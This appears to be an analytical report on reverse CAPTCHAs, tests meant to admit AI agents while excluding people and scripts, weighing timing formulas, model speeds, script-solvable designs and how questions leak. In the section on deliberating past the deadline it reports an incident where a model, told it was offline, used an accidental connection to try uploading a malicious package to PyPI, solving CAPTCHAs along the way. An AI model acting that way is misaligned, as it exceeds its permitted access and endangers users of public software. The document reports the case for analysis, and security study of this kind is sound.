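In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) measured people and agents on the same task. They wanted to slow down agents that overload websites, rather than keep humans out as a reverse CAPTCHA does. Their method made agents solve puzzles that require a lot of computation. They ran a small human study to see whether an attacker could avoid that computation by paying people to solve the puzzles.

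Each puzzle, called a reasoning gate, hides a word, and the applicant finds its letters by answering clues from different subjects. In an easy example, the clues include the ancient epic about the siege of Troy (the *Iliad*, giving I) and the layering of social classes (stratification, giving S), and the hidden word is "isles". Harder puzzles have ten or more clues. The website admits applicants who solve a minimum number of puzzles.

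Ten people took part without help from a language model. The researchers compared them with two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, each connected in two ways. In one, the model used a web page through Browser Use, a program that lets a model operate a browser. In the other, it received the puzzles directly through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

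| Applicant | Admitted | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| People without internet access | 2 of 10 | 11 min 30 s |
| People with internet access | 6 of 10 | 11 min |
| o3-mini through a web page | 10 of 10 | 2 min 35 s |
| o3 through a web page | 10 of 10 | 4 min 50 s |
| o3-mini with direct access | 10 of 10 | 30 s |
| o3 with direct access | 10 of 10 | 17 s |

The people were slower than the agents in every comparison, and they often failed even when given 11 minutes. Internet access tripled the number who succeeded but hardly changed the average time.

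The results support one part of Xu and colleagues' argument, that leaving out thinking time makes their formula cautious. The easy example above has about 70 words, which an average adult would read in 18 seconds. Even if a session contained several longer puzzles, people must have spent most of the 11 minutes finding answers. For a task that requires real thought, the formula could greatly underestimate how long people take.

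The study is weaker evidence about a reading test with a 15-second deadline. Reasoning gates depend on general knowledge, which Xu and colleagues' criteria rule out, whereas a reading test supplies all the facts, and a person can search for them. Kumar and colleagues also report average times, but the security of a deadline depends on the fastest people. One very knowledgeable participant could have finished in a few minutes without changing the average much.

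Ten people are also too few to establish a low rate of false acceptance. If ten people try to beat a deadline and all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that fewer than 1% of people can pass, about 300 would have to try and all fail. They should be fast readers who have practised on similar texts and have a reason to pass, because those people are the most likely to get past the verifier.

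## How long a capable agent needs

The deadline also has to leave enough time for the agents that the verifier wants to admit. A language model takes in the whole text in one pass, a step that engineers call prefill, because it can process all the words in parallel. It then writes its output one token at a time, and every token takes a further pass because it depends on the ones before it. Finally, the agent acts on the output, for example by sending a web request. For a text of L tokens and an answer of A tokens, Xu and colleagues add up these steps as follows:

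T_LLM ≈ T_prefill(L) + A · T_tok + T_action.

They put T_prefill at under a second and T_tok, the time per output token, at 20 to 50 milliseconds. A ten-token answer therefore takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to write. They give no figure for T_action, but if a web request takes a few tenths of a second, the whole round should take about 1 to 2 seconds.

Reading takes up most of a person's time on the test but very little of a model's. Claude models accept inputs of up to a million tokens, according to the research group Epoch AI, while the texts in the published trial averaged 682 tokens. Doubling the length of an average text would add more than two minutes for a person reading every word but, by the formula, less than a second for an agent.

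### The tokens that the formula leaves out

In the trial, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, took a median of 7.1 seconds per round, several times longer than the formula predicts.

The main reason is probably that A counts only the answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each of those tokens takes as long as a token of the answer. The agent also has to write the web request that carries the answer. If R is the number of these extra tokens, the formula becomes

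T_LLM ≈ T_prefill(L) + (R + A) · T_tok + T_action.

If prefill and the web request together take 1.3 seconds, 5.8 seconds of the median round remain, enough to write between 116 and 290 tokens. The agent therefore probably wrote well over a hundred tokens to give an answer of ten or fewer, although delays at the model's servers could account for part of the time.

An agent that takes 20 to 50 milliseconds to generate each token can produce only 300 to 750 tokens before a 15-second deadline, even if reading and acting take no time. A model could easily use 750 tokens, or about 560 words, to list the facts about five enzymes, compare them and check its conclusion.

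Xu and colleagues give inconsistent writing speeds. Their paper is also the source of the 50 to 200 tokens a second in the factory example, which works out to only 5 to 20 milliseconds per token. At 200 tokens a second, an agent could write 3,000 tokens in 15 seconds.

### How fast current models are

Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, measured 69 tokens a second for Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model released in September 2026. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5 and a "fast mode" that is about 2.5 times quicker. Specialised models are much faster. Mercury 2 reached 939 tokens a second in July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*.

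| Model | Tokens per second | Tokens in 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | about 790 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69 | about 1,040 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | about 1,980 |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | about 14,100 |

At their ordinary speeds, the two leading models take slightly less than the 20 to 50 milliseconds in the formula. But 790 or 1,040 tokens is still not much for a model that reasons at length.

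How much a model reasons depends partly on its effort setting, which the agent's operator usually chooses in advance. Opus 5 has five levels, and the default is "high", the third. Artificial Analysis measures the time to the first token of the answer, which includes any time spent reasoning. The shortest time for Fable 5.1 was 2.27 seconds, at its lowest effort setting, which would leave an agent more than 12 seconds to write and send its request. An agent on a high setting for difficult work would have less time, and its operator may not know in advance that it will face a timed test.

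*Streaming TTFT Benchmark* (Ganglani, 2026), a developer's own comparison, measured 290 milliseconds to the first token for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This supports the claim that prefill is fast, but if the first token starts a long chain of reasoning, the answer may come much later.

### Response times in a comparable task

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck et al., 2026) measured response times and output lengths on a task with short replies. A language model acted as a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to observe attackers. It played the part of a web server and had to make up a convincing reply to each request from an AI hacking agent. The study used five inexpensive models, of the kind an operator might use to run many agents.

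The last column of the table applies Xu and colleagues' 20 to 50 milliseconds to every token that each model wrote, including its reasoning.

| Model | Median response time | Average tokens per response | Predicted writing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.3 s | 214 | 4.3–10.7 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.7 s | 454 | 9.1–22.7 s |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 4.3 s | 89 | 1.8–4.5 s |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9.6 s | 292 | 5.8–14.6 s |
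| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.7 s | 549 | 11.0–27.5 s |

Even the fastest model took more than 3 seconds, although a server's reply is usually routine text. The formula is fairly accurate when it includes all the tokens. Three of the five medians fall within the predicted range, and the two Gemini models were faster than predicted. The comparison is rough because it uses average lengths but median times.

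All five medians are below 15 seconds, but Claude Haiku 4.5's is only 1.3 seconds below. An agent with that median would be late in many rounds, and it has to be on time in three in a row.

A model can reply in under a second. In a further experiment, Vero and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model DiffusionGemma on their own hardware, and it responded in 0.6 seconds, compared with 2.5 for Gemini 3 Flash. It was less accurate, though, passing 89% of the tests of whether it imitated the server correctly, compared with 97% for Gemini 3 Flash.

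Among the five models in the table, however, the faster models were not consistently less accurate. Gemini 3 Flash was both the fastest and the most accurate. GPT 5.4 Nano wrote the fewest tokens and was the least accurate, at 71%. The time an agent needs therefore depends heavily on which model it uses, and a verifier can't infer it from the difficulty of the question alone.

### Network delay

Timing replies alone would put distant agents at a disadvantage, so Xu and colleagues' verifier subtracts the time a message takes to travel to the applicant and back. It estimates this time from the TCP handshake, the short exchange that opens a connection between two computers. If the round trip takes 0.3 seconds and the answer arrives after 7.4 seconds, the verifier records 7.1.

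This correction covers only the connection between the verifier and the applicant. An agent often runs on one computer while its model runs in a data centre elsewhere, and the handshake doesn't measure the delay between them. Time spent in a queue at the model's servers also counts against the agent. If the agent connects through a proxy (an intermediate server that passes on its requests), the handshake may measure only the delay to the proxy. The verifier makes its estimate at the start of the session, so it doesn't correct for a connection that slows down later.

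The subtraction also gives applicants a reason to cheat. Someone who could delay the handshake by 30 seconds would have 45 seconds to answer instead of 15. Xu and colleagues chose the handshake because the operating system handles it, so delaying it would require tampering with the system's networking software, not just adding a pause to a program. Capping the deduction at perhaps one second would remove most of the benefit of cheating while still helping nearly all honest agents.

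### Wrong answers

In the published trial, wrong answers ended more sessions than lateness did. Twenty full sessions of three rounds would have produced 60 rounds, but Xu and colleagues recorded only 47. A session that stops early loses at most two rounds, so at least seven sessions must have stopped early. The agent met every deadline in 18 of the 20 sessions, so lateness can explain at most two of the early stops. Wrong answers must have caused at least five.

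These errors may come from the test rather than the agent's reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the stories and the answer key, and if the key contains a mistake, the verifier will mark a correct answer wrong. The verifier compares strings of characters, so it can also reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. To reduce this problem, the instructions for writing questions call for two to five acceptable versions of each answer, such as "18.6" with and without its unit.

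An agent can often avoid mistakes by reasoning for longer, but then it is more likely to be late. This links the two parts of the completeness error, δ_hard for wrong answers and δ_latency for late ones. An operator who tells an agent to hurry may reduce δ_latency but increase δ_hard.

### Refusals

An agent may also refuse to take the test, because developers often train models not to help with tasks that look like abuse, which can include solving CAPTCHAs. The evidence that this affects reverse CAPTCHAs is anecdotal. *Prove you are a robot*, a Hacker News post by lukasec, presented a reverse CAPTCHA from the company behind Browser Use. One user replied that Claude Code had refused immediately, with an error message saying that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy.

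The message didn't specify which part of the policy was involved. The refusal may have come from the challenge's resemblance to a CAPTCHA or from its format, which broke up the words of a maths problem with stray punctuation and wrote the numbers in Chinese characters. An agent might not refuse a test in ordinary prose. Xu and colleagues also used Claude Code, and the only reason they give for sessions ending early is wrong answers.

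Refusals matter more than their frequency suggests, because they are probably not random. If an agent's safeguards block the test once, they may well block it on every retry. The verifier would then turn away agents with stricter safeguards and admit those with looser ones. A service that cares how its agents behave would presumably prefer the opposite.

### Deliberating past the deadline

A capable model can also fail by checking its work for too long. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the clearest example, which occurred in a security test built by an outside partner. Claude Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public index of Python software, and had to solve image puzzles to open an account there.

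These included the case Schneier quoted from Dellinger's *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* (2026), in which the odd-shape puzzle expired while the model was still rechecking the images. InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that even after the model had learned to solve the puzzles, it reasoned about them for more than two minutes, by which time the website no longer accepted its solution. That is more than eight times the 15 seconds in Xu and colleagues' trial.

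The model eventually succeeded by working faster. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026), the model needed about 150 pages of reasoning to work out that it had to finish before a security code expired. So it could solve the puzzles but was slow to realize that time mattered. This suggests that a reverse CAPTCHA should state the deadline in its instructions. That would give people little help, because knowing the deadline wouldn't let them read much faster.

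Image puzzles are weak evidence about reading tests, but a text can also make a model reason for a long time. Xu and colleagues' stories contain misleading early conclusions, so a careful model has reason to recheck its answer. In the Hacker News discussion, another user reported that Browser Use's text challenge had sent Google's Gemma 4 into an endless loop.

### Whether the gap will widen

Xu and colleagues expect the gap between people and agents to grow, because models will run faster and reason better while the limits of human reading and thinking stay the same. This is very plausible for a fixed text and a fixed amount of reasoning, but the amount of reasoning may not stay fixed.

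Evidence from recent models is mixed. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as its predecessor, Fable 5, on the collection of tests that Artificial Analysis (2026) uses to rank models. An increase of that size could make an agent miss a deadline. For example, an agent that writes 50 tokens a second and spends 1.5 seconds on reading and acting finishes in 9.5 seconds if it writes 400 tokens. If it writes 680, it takes 15.1 seconds and fails.

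OpenAI's newer models use fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that on coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra needed only a third of the tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol used at its highest setting. By November, OpenAI's models offered most of the best available combinations of high scores and short outputs, and the only model from another company in that group was Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). These tests are much harder than a question about a page of text, so the ratios may not hold for a reverse CAPTCHA. A better model might also answer an easy question correctly at a low effort setting when an older one needed a high setting.

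The gap also depends on which people and agents are compared. Xu and colleagues' formulas imply that people need about a hundred times as long as agents. With the agents' measured median of 7.1 seconds, against 148 seconds for people, the ratio falls to 21. But a verifier has to separate the fastest people from the slowest agents it is meant to admit. Someone who read the enzyme question first and then scanned for the answer might need just under 20 seconds. If an agent took 13.7 seconds, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the honeypot study, the ratio would be only about 1.5. Faster top-end models don't widen this gap unless operators of slow agents switch to them.

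A verifier can try to widen the gap by scattering the evidence over more paragraphs, which slows down a person who searches the text instead of reading it. But this also gives the agent more to reason about before it answers.

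## The reasoning task and the exclusion of scripts

A deadline can't keep scripts out, because a script is faster than any agent. The task has to exclude them, but many open-source reverse CAPTCHAs use tasks that a short program can perform.

### Tests that need only computation

BOTCHA, an open-source project, offers a speed test that gives the applicant 500 milliseconds to return the SHA-256 hash of each of five numbers. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a string of apparently random characters. Most programming languages can compute it in a line or two, and an illustration on BOTCHA's features page shows all five hashes solved in 47 milliseconds.

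A language model can't compute the hashes by reasoning. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per token, it could write only 10 to 25 tokens before the deadline, too few even to write a program that computes them. An agent can therefore pass only if its operator has installed the solving code beforehand. BOTCHA supplies that code as a function that runs without a model, so a script that calls it also passes. The speed test thus admits scripts, which the verifier wants to exclude, and rejects capable agents that don't have the code installed.

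BOTCHA's default test adds three reasoning questions, which should be harder for a script. But an applicant can skip the test and buy an access token for a tenth of a cent, so holding a token doesn't prove that anyone answered the questions.

Humanproof allows three seconds. In one of its four tasks, applicants must produce a 366-day calendar with computed values for each day, which supposedly takes an AI about 500 milliseconds. If each day took only ten tokens, the calendar would be 3,660 tokens long. Even at 939 tokens a second, the speed Artificial Analysis measured for Mercury 2, a model would need almost four seconds, so 500 milliseconds is plausible only for a program. Another task, listing words whose first letters spell a phrase, looks more like a language task, but a program could probably pass it with a stored list of 26 words, one for each letter.

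The software company monday.com published HATCHA and uses it to check agents that sign up for its platform, according to UC Today's *monday.com Opens Its Platform to AI Agents*. An applicant has 30 seconds to multiply two five-digit numbers, reverse a string, count a character, find the k-th smallest of 15 numbers or decode binary into text. A few lines of code can do any of these. The multiplication doesn't keep people out either, since someone with a calculator needs to type only ten digits and copy a product of at most ten. Counting a character is also an odd choice because Wang and colleagues used a similar task in 2023 to catch language models. A current agent can get the count by running code, but so can a script.

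openclaw's *moltcaptcha* combines creative writing with arithmetic. The applicant has to write a text whose characters add up to an exact total, with each character counted by its number in ASCII, a standard code for text. The letters of "cat" add up to 312 and those of "dog" to 314, so a program can swap interchangeable words until the total is right. Xu and colleagues list this among the tests that a ten-line script can pass. A verifier could make it harder by judging whether the text is any good, but for that it would need a model or a human reader.

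### Plain-language instructions

In some designs, the applicant must work out the computation from written instructions. Xu and colleagues consider one of these, Agent Captcha, the earlier test closest to their own. A guestbook for agents, also named BOTCHA, sets the same kind of task. The applicant receives a block of data and a few instructions such as "flip all bits in each byte", some of which are decoys. It has 30 seconds to carry out the real steps and submit a hash of the result. The site tells agents to write and run a Python script, and the two agents in its log took about 11 and 12 seconds.

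A fixed program can follow the instructions as long as its rules cover the wording. The wording varies, so the applicant has to interpret it, but the guestbook has only ten kinds of operation, and a programmer could write rules that recognise each one. Capgent, a similar service, includes instruction parsers and a solver in its own software kit.

| Test | Task | Time limit | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
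| BOTCHA, speed test | Five SHA-256 hashes | 0.5 s | The applicant ran code prepared in advance |
| Humanproof | Calendar, prime numbers, sequence or word list | 3 s | The applicant almost certainly ran a program |
| HATCHA | Arithmetic, sorting or text conversion | 30 s | The applicant used a computer or calculator |
| MoltCaptcha | Text with an exact character total | Not stated | The applicant can search for suitable words |
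| BOTCHA, guestbook | Byte operations described in English | 30 s | The applicant ran code and had a model or rules to interpret the steps |

Some developers make only modest claims for these tests. solwater, who built a test that allows 200 milliseconds for a hashing puzzle, wrote that it is not meant to show who the applicant is, only to enforce a tempo. When a Hacker News user objected that a person with some technical skill could write a bot to pass LZK's hash-only sign-up, LZK replied that the aim was just to remove the button that non-technical people would click. Another user later posted a few lines of browser code that pass the sign-up.

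Even after the formal proposal, developers have not settled whether these tests must exclude scripts. In *Academics Just Formalized "Reverse CAPTCHAs"*, Pechnicki presents the imrobot library as a working implementation of Xu and colleagues' concept. Its task is a chain of fixed operations, such as reversing a string and hashing the result. The steps arrive as structured data, so a script doesn't have to interpret language.

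agentproof comes closer to a reading test. In its published example, scrambled lines describe words by colour and position, and the applicant has to keep the amber ones, sort them and join them with hyphens. The scrambling consists mostly of mixed capitals and digits in place of letters, as in "h4Rb0r" for "harbor". A programmer who knew this template could undo the substitutions and sort the words in a short script. The library has no built-in solver for these text puzzles, but its documentation warns that a pass doesn't prove protection against every scripted solver.

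These tasks share a weakness in that one solution works for all later ones. If an agent writes a program to compute five hashes, that program will pass tomorrow's test without the agent. Answering a question about an unfamiliar text produces no such program. This is a good reason to prefer reading tasks, provided that the texts are unfamiliar and an applicant has to understand them.

### Three linked texts

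Xu and colleagues build their test from sets of three technical texts about the same case, with three questions for each text. The texts cover biochemistry, cybersecurity, clinical trials, food safety and financial markets. The test excludes the humanities because their questions often have several defensible answers, while the verifier needs exactly one.

A session runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks a set at random, and one question for each of its three texts.
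2. It sends the first text and question, which the applicant can answer without any earlier information.
3. If the answer is correct and on time, the verifier sends the second text. This refers to findings from the first without repeating them, for example as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous", and may revise them.
4. The third text refers to findings from both earlier rounds.
5. The verifier accepts only if all three answers are correct and on time. It stops at the first failure, or after 120 seconds in total.

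Two rounds would be enough to test action, reasoning and memory. Xu and colleagues add a third to give applicants more to remember. The links between rounds also prevent an applicant from giving the three texts to three helpers at once, since the later texts make little sense without the earlier ones.

The verifier chooses each question independently, so the first question may not cover the fact that the second text depends on. An applicant that stored only its answers could lack that fact when it needs it, so it also has to keep the earlier texts, or at least good notes on them.

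The verifier checks an answer by ignoring capitalization, converting special characters to a standard form and comparing the result with the stored answers. This is fast and needs no model. Kumar and colleagues point out that an applicant could hide instructions in its answer if a language model were the judge, and this method avoids that danger.

The instructions for generating the texts include several measures against scripts. The model that writes the texts must describe every candidate answer in neutral or positive terms and avoid labels such as "confirmed" or "ruled out". The right answer should differ from the others only in details, such as whether a result recurred or had an outside cause. The model must also spread the evidence across separate paragraphs, include irrelevant numbers, refer to the same thing by different names, and add an early conclusion that later evidence overturns.

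### A round in miniature

An invented text, much shorter than the real ones, can show how these measures work together:

> A lorry carried vaccine in three cold units, Ash, Elm and Oak, all recently serviced. The driver's first report blamed Elm for the spoiled doses, because its alarm had sounded during the night. Oak reached 11 °C for ten minutes while the driver refuelled. Ash held a steady 9 °C from midnight until dawn. An engineer later traced the alarm to a loose door sensor and found that the air inside had stayed at 5 °C. The vaccine tolerates up to half an hour above 8 °C.

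The question is: "In which unit did the vaccine spoil?"

A script that looks for the name nearest to "spoiled" answers Elm, which is the driver's mistaken conclusion. A script that looks for the highest temperature answers Oak, but Oak was too warm for only ten minutes. To reach the correct answer, Ash, the applicant has to apply the limit in the last sentence to the temperatures given earlier and realise that "the air inside" means the air inside Elm. The phrase "held a steady 9 °C" makes the faulty unit sound reliable.

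The verifier would accept "Ash" or "ash", but would reject "the Ash unit" unless the stored answers included that version. It would then send a second text, which might list the thermostats in several units and say that the unit responsible for the loss had the same thermostat as one on another lorry. The question would be which other lorry needs checking. An applicant that had forgotten Ash, or the text that identified it, couldn't answer.

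Two simple rules fail on this example, but a program written for texts that always give temperatures, durations and a limit could compare them and find Ash. How well the test excludes scripts therefore depends on how varied its texts are.

### When matching words is enough

Xu and colleagues print three questions with their sample report on five enzymes, and a script could answer all of them without understanding anything.

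The sentence that introduces the correct enzyme, PFK1, shares four content words with the question about the persistent deviation: "enzyme", "exhibited", "deviation" and "independent". The sentences that introduce the other four enzymes share two, one, none and none. A script could pick the sentence with the most matches and return the name in it.

The other two questions are just as easy. One asks for an alert tier, and the phrase "alert tier" appears only once in the text, immediately before the answer, "amber". The other asks how many "independent replicate assays" confirmed the deviation, and that phrase also appears only once, immediately after the answer, "three".

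One sample can't show how many of the other questions have the same flaw. Better questions are possible, since the word-matching program that Zou and colleagues tried on exam passages scored close to chance. But the sample doesn't follow the instructions for writing it, which called for paraphrases and questions that a keyword search couldn't answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that poorly written texts may let scripts pass, but they didn't run any scripts on their own texts.

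Their guide for writing new questions recommends giving each one to a second language model and discarding it if the model reaches a different answer. This tests whether an agent can answer the question, but doesn't rule out that a script could too. An operator could easily check this by running a few word-matching programs on every new question and discarding any that the programs answer correctly.

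### 540 sessions but only 180 questions

The prototype has five fields with four sets of texts each. With three questions to choose from in each of three rounds, the number of possible sessions is

5 × 4 × 3³ = 540.

Xu and colleagues argue that enough combinations make it infeasible to prepare answers in advance, even if part of the collection leaks. But a cheat doesn't need to have seen the same session before, only the three questions in it. The number of different questions is

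20 sets × 3 texts × 3 questions = 180,

and each has a fixed answer that doesn't depend on which questions came before it.

Suppose someone runs a capable agent through the test repeatedly and lists every question with its accepted answer. Each question appears in one session out of 60 on average, so after n complete sessions, the chance that a given question is on the list is 1 − (59/60)ⁿ. The table compares the share of sessions already seen in exactly the same form with the share of new sessions that a script could pass using only the list.

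| Sessions recorded | Exact sessions seen | Questions seen | New sessions the list covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 11% | 64% | 34% |
| 100 | 17% | 81% | 59% |
| 200 | 31% | 97% | 91% |

At the measured median of 7.1 seconds per round, an agent could complete 100 sessions in about 36 minutes. Collecting the answers would take somewhat longer because some attempts would fail. A script using those answers would then pass more than half of new sessions without a language model. A person could use the answers too, because searching for a question takes much less time than reading the text.

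Adding questions to the existing texts helps less than the formula suggests, because going from three questions per text to six raises the number of possible sessions eightfold, to 4,320, but only doubles the number of questions, to 360. Kumar and colleagues want billions of different problems for their own puzzles, so that a service can give every request a new one and applicants gain little from memorising old ones.

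Xu and colleagues propose replacing the texts periodically and retiring any set that becomes exposed. But a verifier can't tell which applicants are keeping a list. The cautious assumption is that a set becomes exposed the first time anyone sees it, which means using each set only once.

That would be expensive for a busy service. Three texts of average length have about 2,050 tokens, so 10,000 sessions a day would require about 20 million tokens of new text, plus the questions and the checks on their answers. A model that writes 53 tokens a second would need about 39 seconds for each set of texts, so the operator would have to prepare them before applicants arrived. A specialist company could spread the cost over many services, as Xu and colleagues suggest, but they would all depend on that company's security and the quality of its questions.

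### A program that only forwards text

Besides ordinary scripts, Xu and colleagues want to exclude programs that only pass text to a language model and return its reply, because in their view such programs lack action.

It is hard to see how this exclusion could work in a test that takes place over the web. To take part at all, a forwarding program has to do three things:

1. Request a session and receive the text and question.
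2. Send them to a language model, along with everything from the earlier rounds.
3. Submit the model's reply as the answer, then repeat the process with the next text.

The first and third steps are web requests, which is how the test defines action. Saving the earlier rounds provides the memory. A programmer could write all of this in a short loop, and the program would have all three capabilities. A version that couldn't make web requests would never receive a question, so the verifier would never need to reject it.

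Xu and colleagues criticise earlier reverse CAPTCHAs because a simple script that forwards the challenge to a model can pass them. The same objection applies to their own prototype, which only sends texts and receives answers, so it never requires the model to decide what action to take.

They reply that a forwarding program with all three capabilities is an agent because the definition ignores how an applicant works internally. BOTCHA's developers similarly hold that someone who writes a script that uses a language model to solve the test has built an AI agent.

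This reply is consistent, but it changes what the test can be said to distinguish. If the questions are good and new, the test separates programs that use a capable language model from programs that don't. It doesn't separate a simple loop around a model from an agent that can plan a task and choose its own tools.

Whether that matters depends on the service. If the goal is only to keep out cheap automation, the boundary may be good enough, because forwarding each question to a model costs money. But on a marketplace where agents hire other agents, a simple loop could pass the test and then be unable to do the job.

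A verifier could test action more rigorously by making the required requests depend on the text. For example, the text might mention a second document for the applicant to fetch, or give a different address for the answer in each round. A fixed loop would fail unless its programmer let the model choose the requests, which would make the program an agent in the ordinary sense too. The extra requests would use up some of an honest agent's 15 seconds.

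## Choosing the time budget: false acceptance against false rejection

The time budget τ is the longest response time that the test accepts. The agents that a service wants usually respond faster than people, but the two distributions of response times can overlap. The share of these agents that take longer than τ is δ_latency. People who answer correctly within τ are false acceptances. Raising τ admits more slow agents and more fast people, and lowering it refuses more of both. Where the distributions overlap, reducing one error increases the other.

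The table gives an invented example. Typical agents have a median of 7 seconds, close to the median in Xu and colleagues' trial. Slow agents have a median of 13.7 seconds, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the honeypot study. People who search the text have a median of 60 seconds. In each group, about two thirds of the times lie within a factor of 1.65 of the median.

| Time budget τ | Typical agents late | Slow agents late | People in time |
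|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 24% | 74% | 0.02% |
| 15 s | 6% | 43% | 0.3% |
| 20 s | 2% | 22% | 1.4% |
| 30 s | 0.2% | 6% | 8% |
| 40 s | 0.02% | 1.6% | 21% |

For typical agents, a 20-second deadline is a reasonable compromise that keeps the false acceptance and false rejection rates at about 2% or less. For slow agents, the two rates are equal at about 29 seconds, where each is 7%. The best deadline therefore depends on which agents the operator wants to admit.

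Changing the deadline does not affect scripts or people who stop reading and guess, because both always answer in time. With five plausible answers, a guess is right 20% of the time. At 15 seconds, guessing causes far more false acceptances than fast reading does, so cutting the deadline to 10 seconds rejects many more agents but barely reduces false acceptances.

### What the trial measured

Xu and colleagues ran Claude Code at a high effort setting and gave it only a description of the task and the verifier's web address, with no software written for the test. In 18 of the 20 sessions, it finished every round within the 15-second limit. They conclude that the agent completes the test "reliably and with substantial timing margin".

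The 90% figure covers only timing, and the agent also gave wrong answers. If Xu and colleagues recorded every round the agent attempted, 20 of the 47 rounds were first rounds and the other 27 were second or third rounds. Every session that reached round three also went through round two, so at most 13 of the 20 sessions reached round three, and at most 65% can have passed.

In the most favourable split of the 47 rounds, six sessions failed in the first round, one failed in the second and 13 passed. The agent would then have passed 40 of the 47 rounds, or 85%.

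A longer deadline would not have helped much. Wrong answers ended at least five of the 20 sessions, so at most 15 would have passed even with no deadline.

The 90% also slightly overstates how often the agent would meet all three deadlines. A session that ended after one wrong answer counts as on time, although the agent never faced the other two deadlines. A late answer ends the session, so the two late sessions contain one late round each, and 45 of the 47 rounds (96%) were on time. If lateness is independent across rounds, an agent with that record would meet three deadlines in a row 88% of the time.

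These differences are small compared with the uncertainty of a 20-session sample. The 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 99% for 18 successes in 20 sessions, and about 41% to 85% for 13 in 20. Both intervals describe one agent at one effort setting, although trials with several language models were promised in the paper's introduction.

Collecting more data would take little testing time. If 59 sessions all met their deadlines, an operator could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of that agent's sessions are late. At the measured median, those sessions would take about 21 minutes. With a 15-second limit on the first round, the 300 or so human attempts needed to show a pass rate below 1% would take about 75 minutes, though recruiting suitable people would be hard.

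### The claimed range of 16 to 89 seconds

Xu and colleagues varied τ from 1 to 600 seconds to find out how precisely an operator must set it. For each value, they calculated the share of agent sessions whose slowest round is within τ and the share of simulated people who finish a single round within τ. They smoothed the agent results by fitting a normal distribution to the logarithms of the times. When τ is between 16 and 89 seconds, more than 95% of agent sessions are on time and fewer than 5% of simulated people finish. They conclude that an operator can set τ anywhere in this range without raising either error rate much.

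The lower end depends on the fitted curve. At 15 seconds the curve gives 94%, while the observed rate was 90%. With 20 sessions, that difference is less than one session, so the data are too sparse to determine whether the 95% point is at 16 seconds or at 20.

The upper end seems to come almost entirely from the assumed reading speed. In the simulation, 5% of the texts have fewer than about 391 tokens. Someone who reads every word at 5 tokens a second and types a ten-token answer needs

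391/5 + 0.35 + 10/0.9 ≈ 90 seconds

for a text of that length. This is nearly the same as the published 89 seconds. The range therefore ends where a person of fixed speed can finish the shortest twentieth of the texts.

The same calculation for someone who scans at 600 words a minute and types a two-token answer gives 32 seconds. If she can stop as soon as she finds the answer, as in the enzyme example, she may need just under 20 seconds. The workable range then shrinks from 16–89 seconds to 16–32, or 16–20.

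Slower agents also narrow the range of workable time budgets, by raising its lower end. With the invented spread in the table above, agents with a median of 13.7 seconds need a budget of about 31 seconds to finish 95% of their rounds on time. For those agents and a good scanner, the range almost disappears.

Xu and colleagues recommend setting the time limit τ to at most a fraction α of the time a person needs to read, understand and respond, with α small enough to exclude even the fastest person. Scanning at 600 words a minute takes 40% as long as reading at the average speed of 238, so α has to be well below 0.4. In the trial, 15 seconds was about 10% of the estimated time a person needs for an average text, but 18% for the shortest. When all texts share one deadline, the shortest gives a person the best chance of passing, so an operator could gain more by dropping the short texts than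 by shortening τ by a few seconds. However, longer texts take agents more processing, which Xu and colleagues count as a drawback.

The two curves also leave out the prototype's 120-second session limit. Three rounds within that limit can average at most 40 seconds each. With τ at 89 seconds, someone who needed 80 seconds per round would be fast enough for each round's deadline but would run out of session time in the second round.

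A single time limit for the whole session can help agents that are only occasionally slow. Suppose an agent takes 6, 7 and 18 seconds in three rounds. It would fail a limit of 15 seconds per round, but its total of 31 seconds is well within a shared budget of 45. A person gains less from a shared budget because she is slow in every round.

### Several rounds and a pass mark

An operator can also reduce errors by changing the number of rounds and how many an applicant must pass. Suppose an agent passes each round with probability 0.9, an intruder (a human or a script) passes with probability 0.3, and the rounds are independent. The results are as follows.

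| Rule | Agent admitted | Intruder admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 2.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 3.1% |
| 5 of 7 | 97.4% | 2.9% |
| 7 of 10 | 98.7% | 1.1% |

Requiring three out of three keeps out most intruders but refuses more than a quarter of the agents. Requiring four out of five keeps out about as many intruders and refuses only 8% of the agents, because it allows one mistake.

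The figures come from the binomial formula. The probability of passing at least j of m rounds, when each has success probability p, is

Σ C(m, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(m−i), summed from i = j to m,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i rounds out of m. von Ahn and colleagues suggest using this formula to find the smallest m for which some pass mark meets both error targets. For a limit of 5% on each error, the answer here is seven rounds with a pass mark of five. Six rounds are not enough, since a pass mark of five refuses 11% of agents and a pass mark of four admits 7% of intruders.

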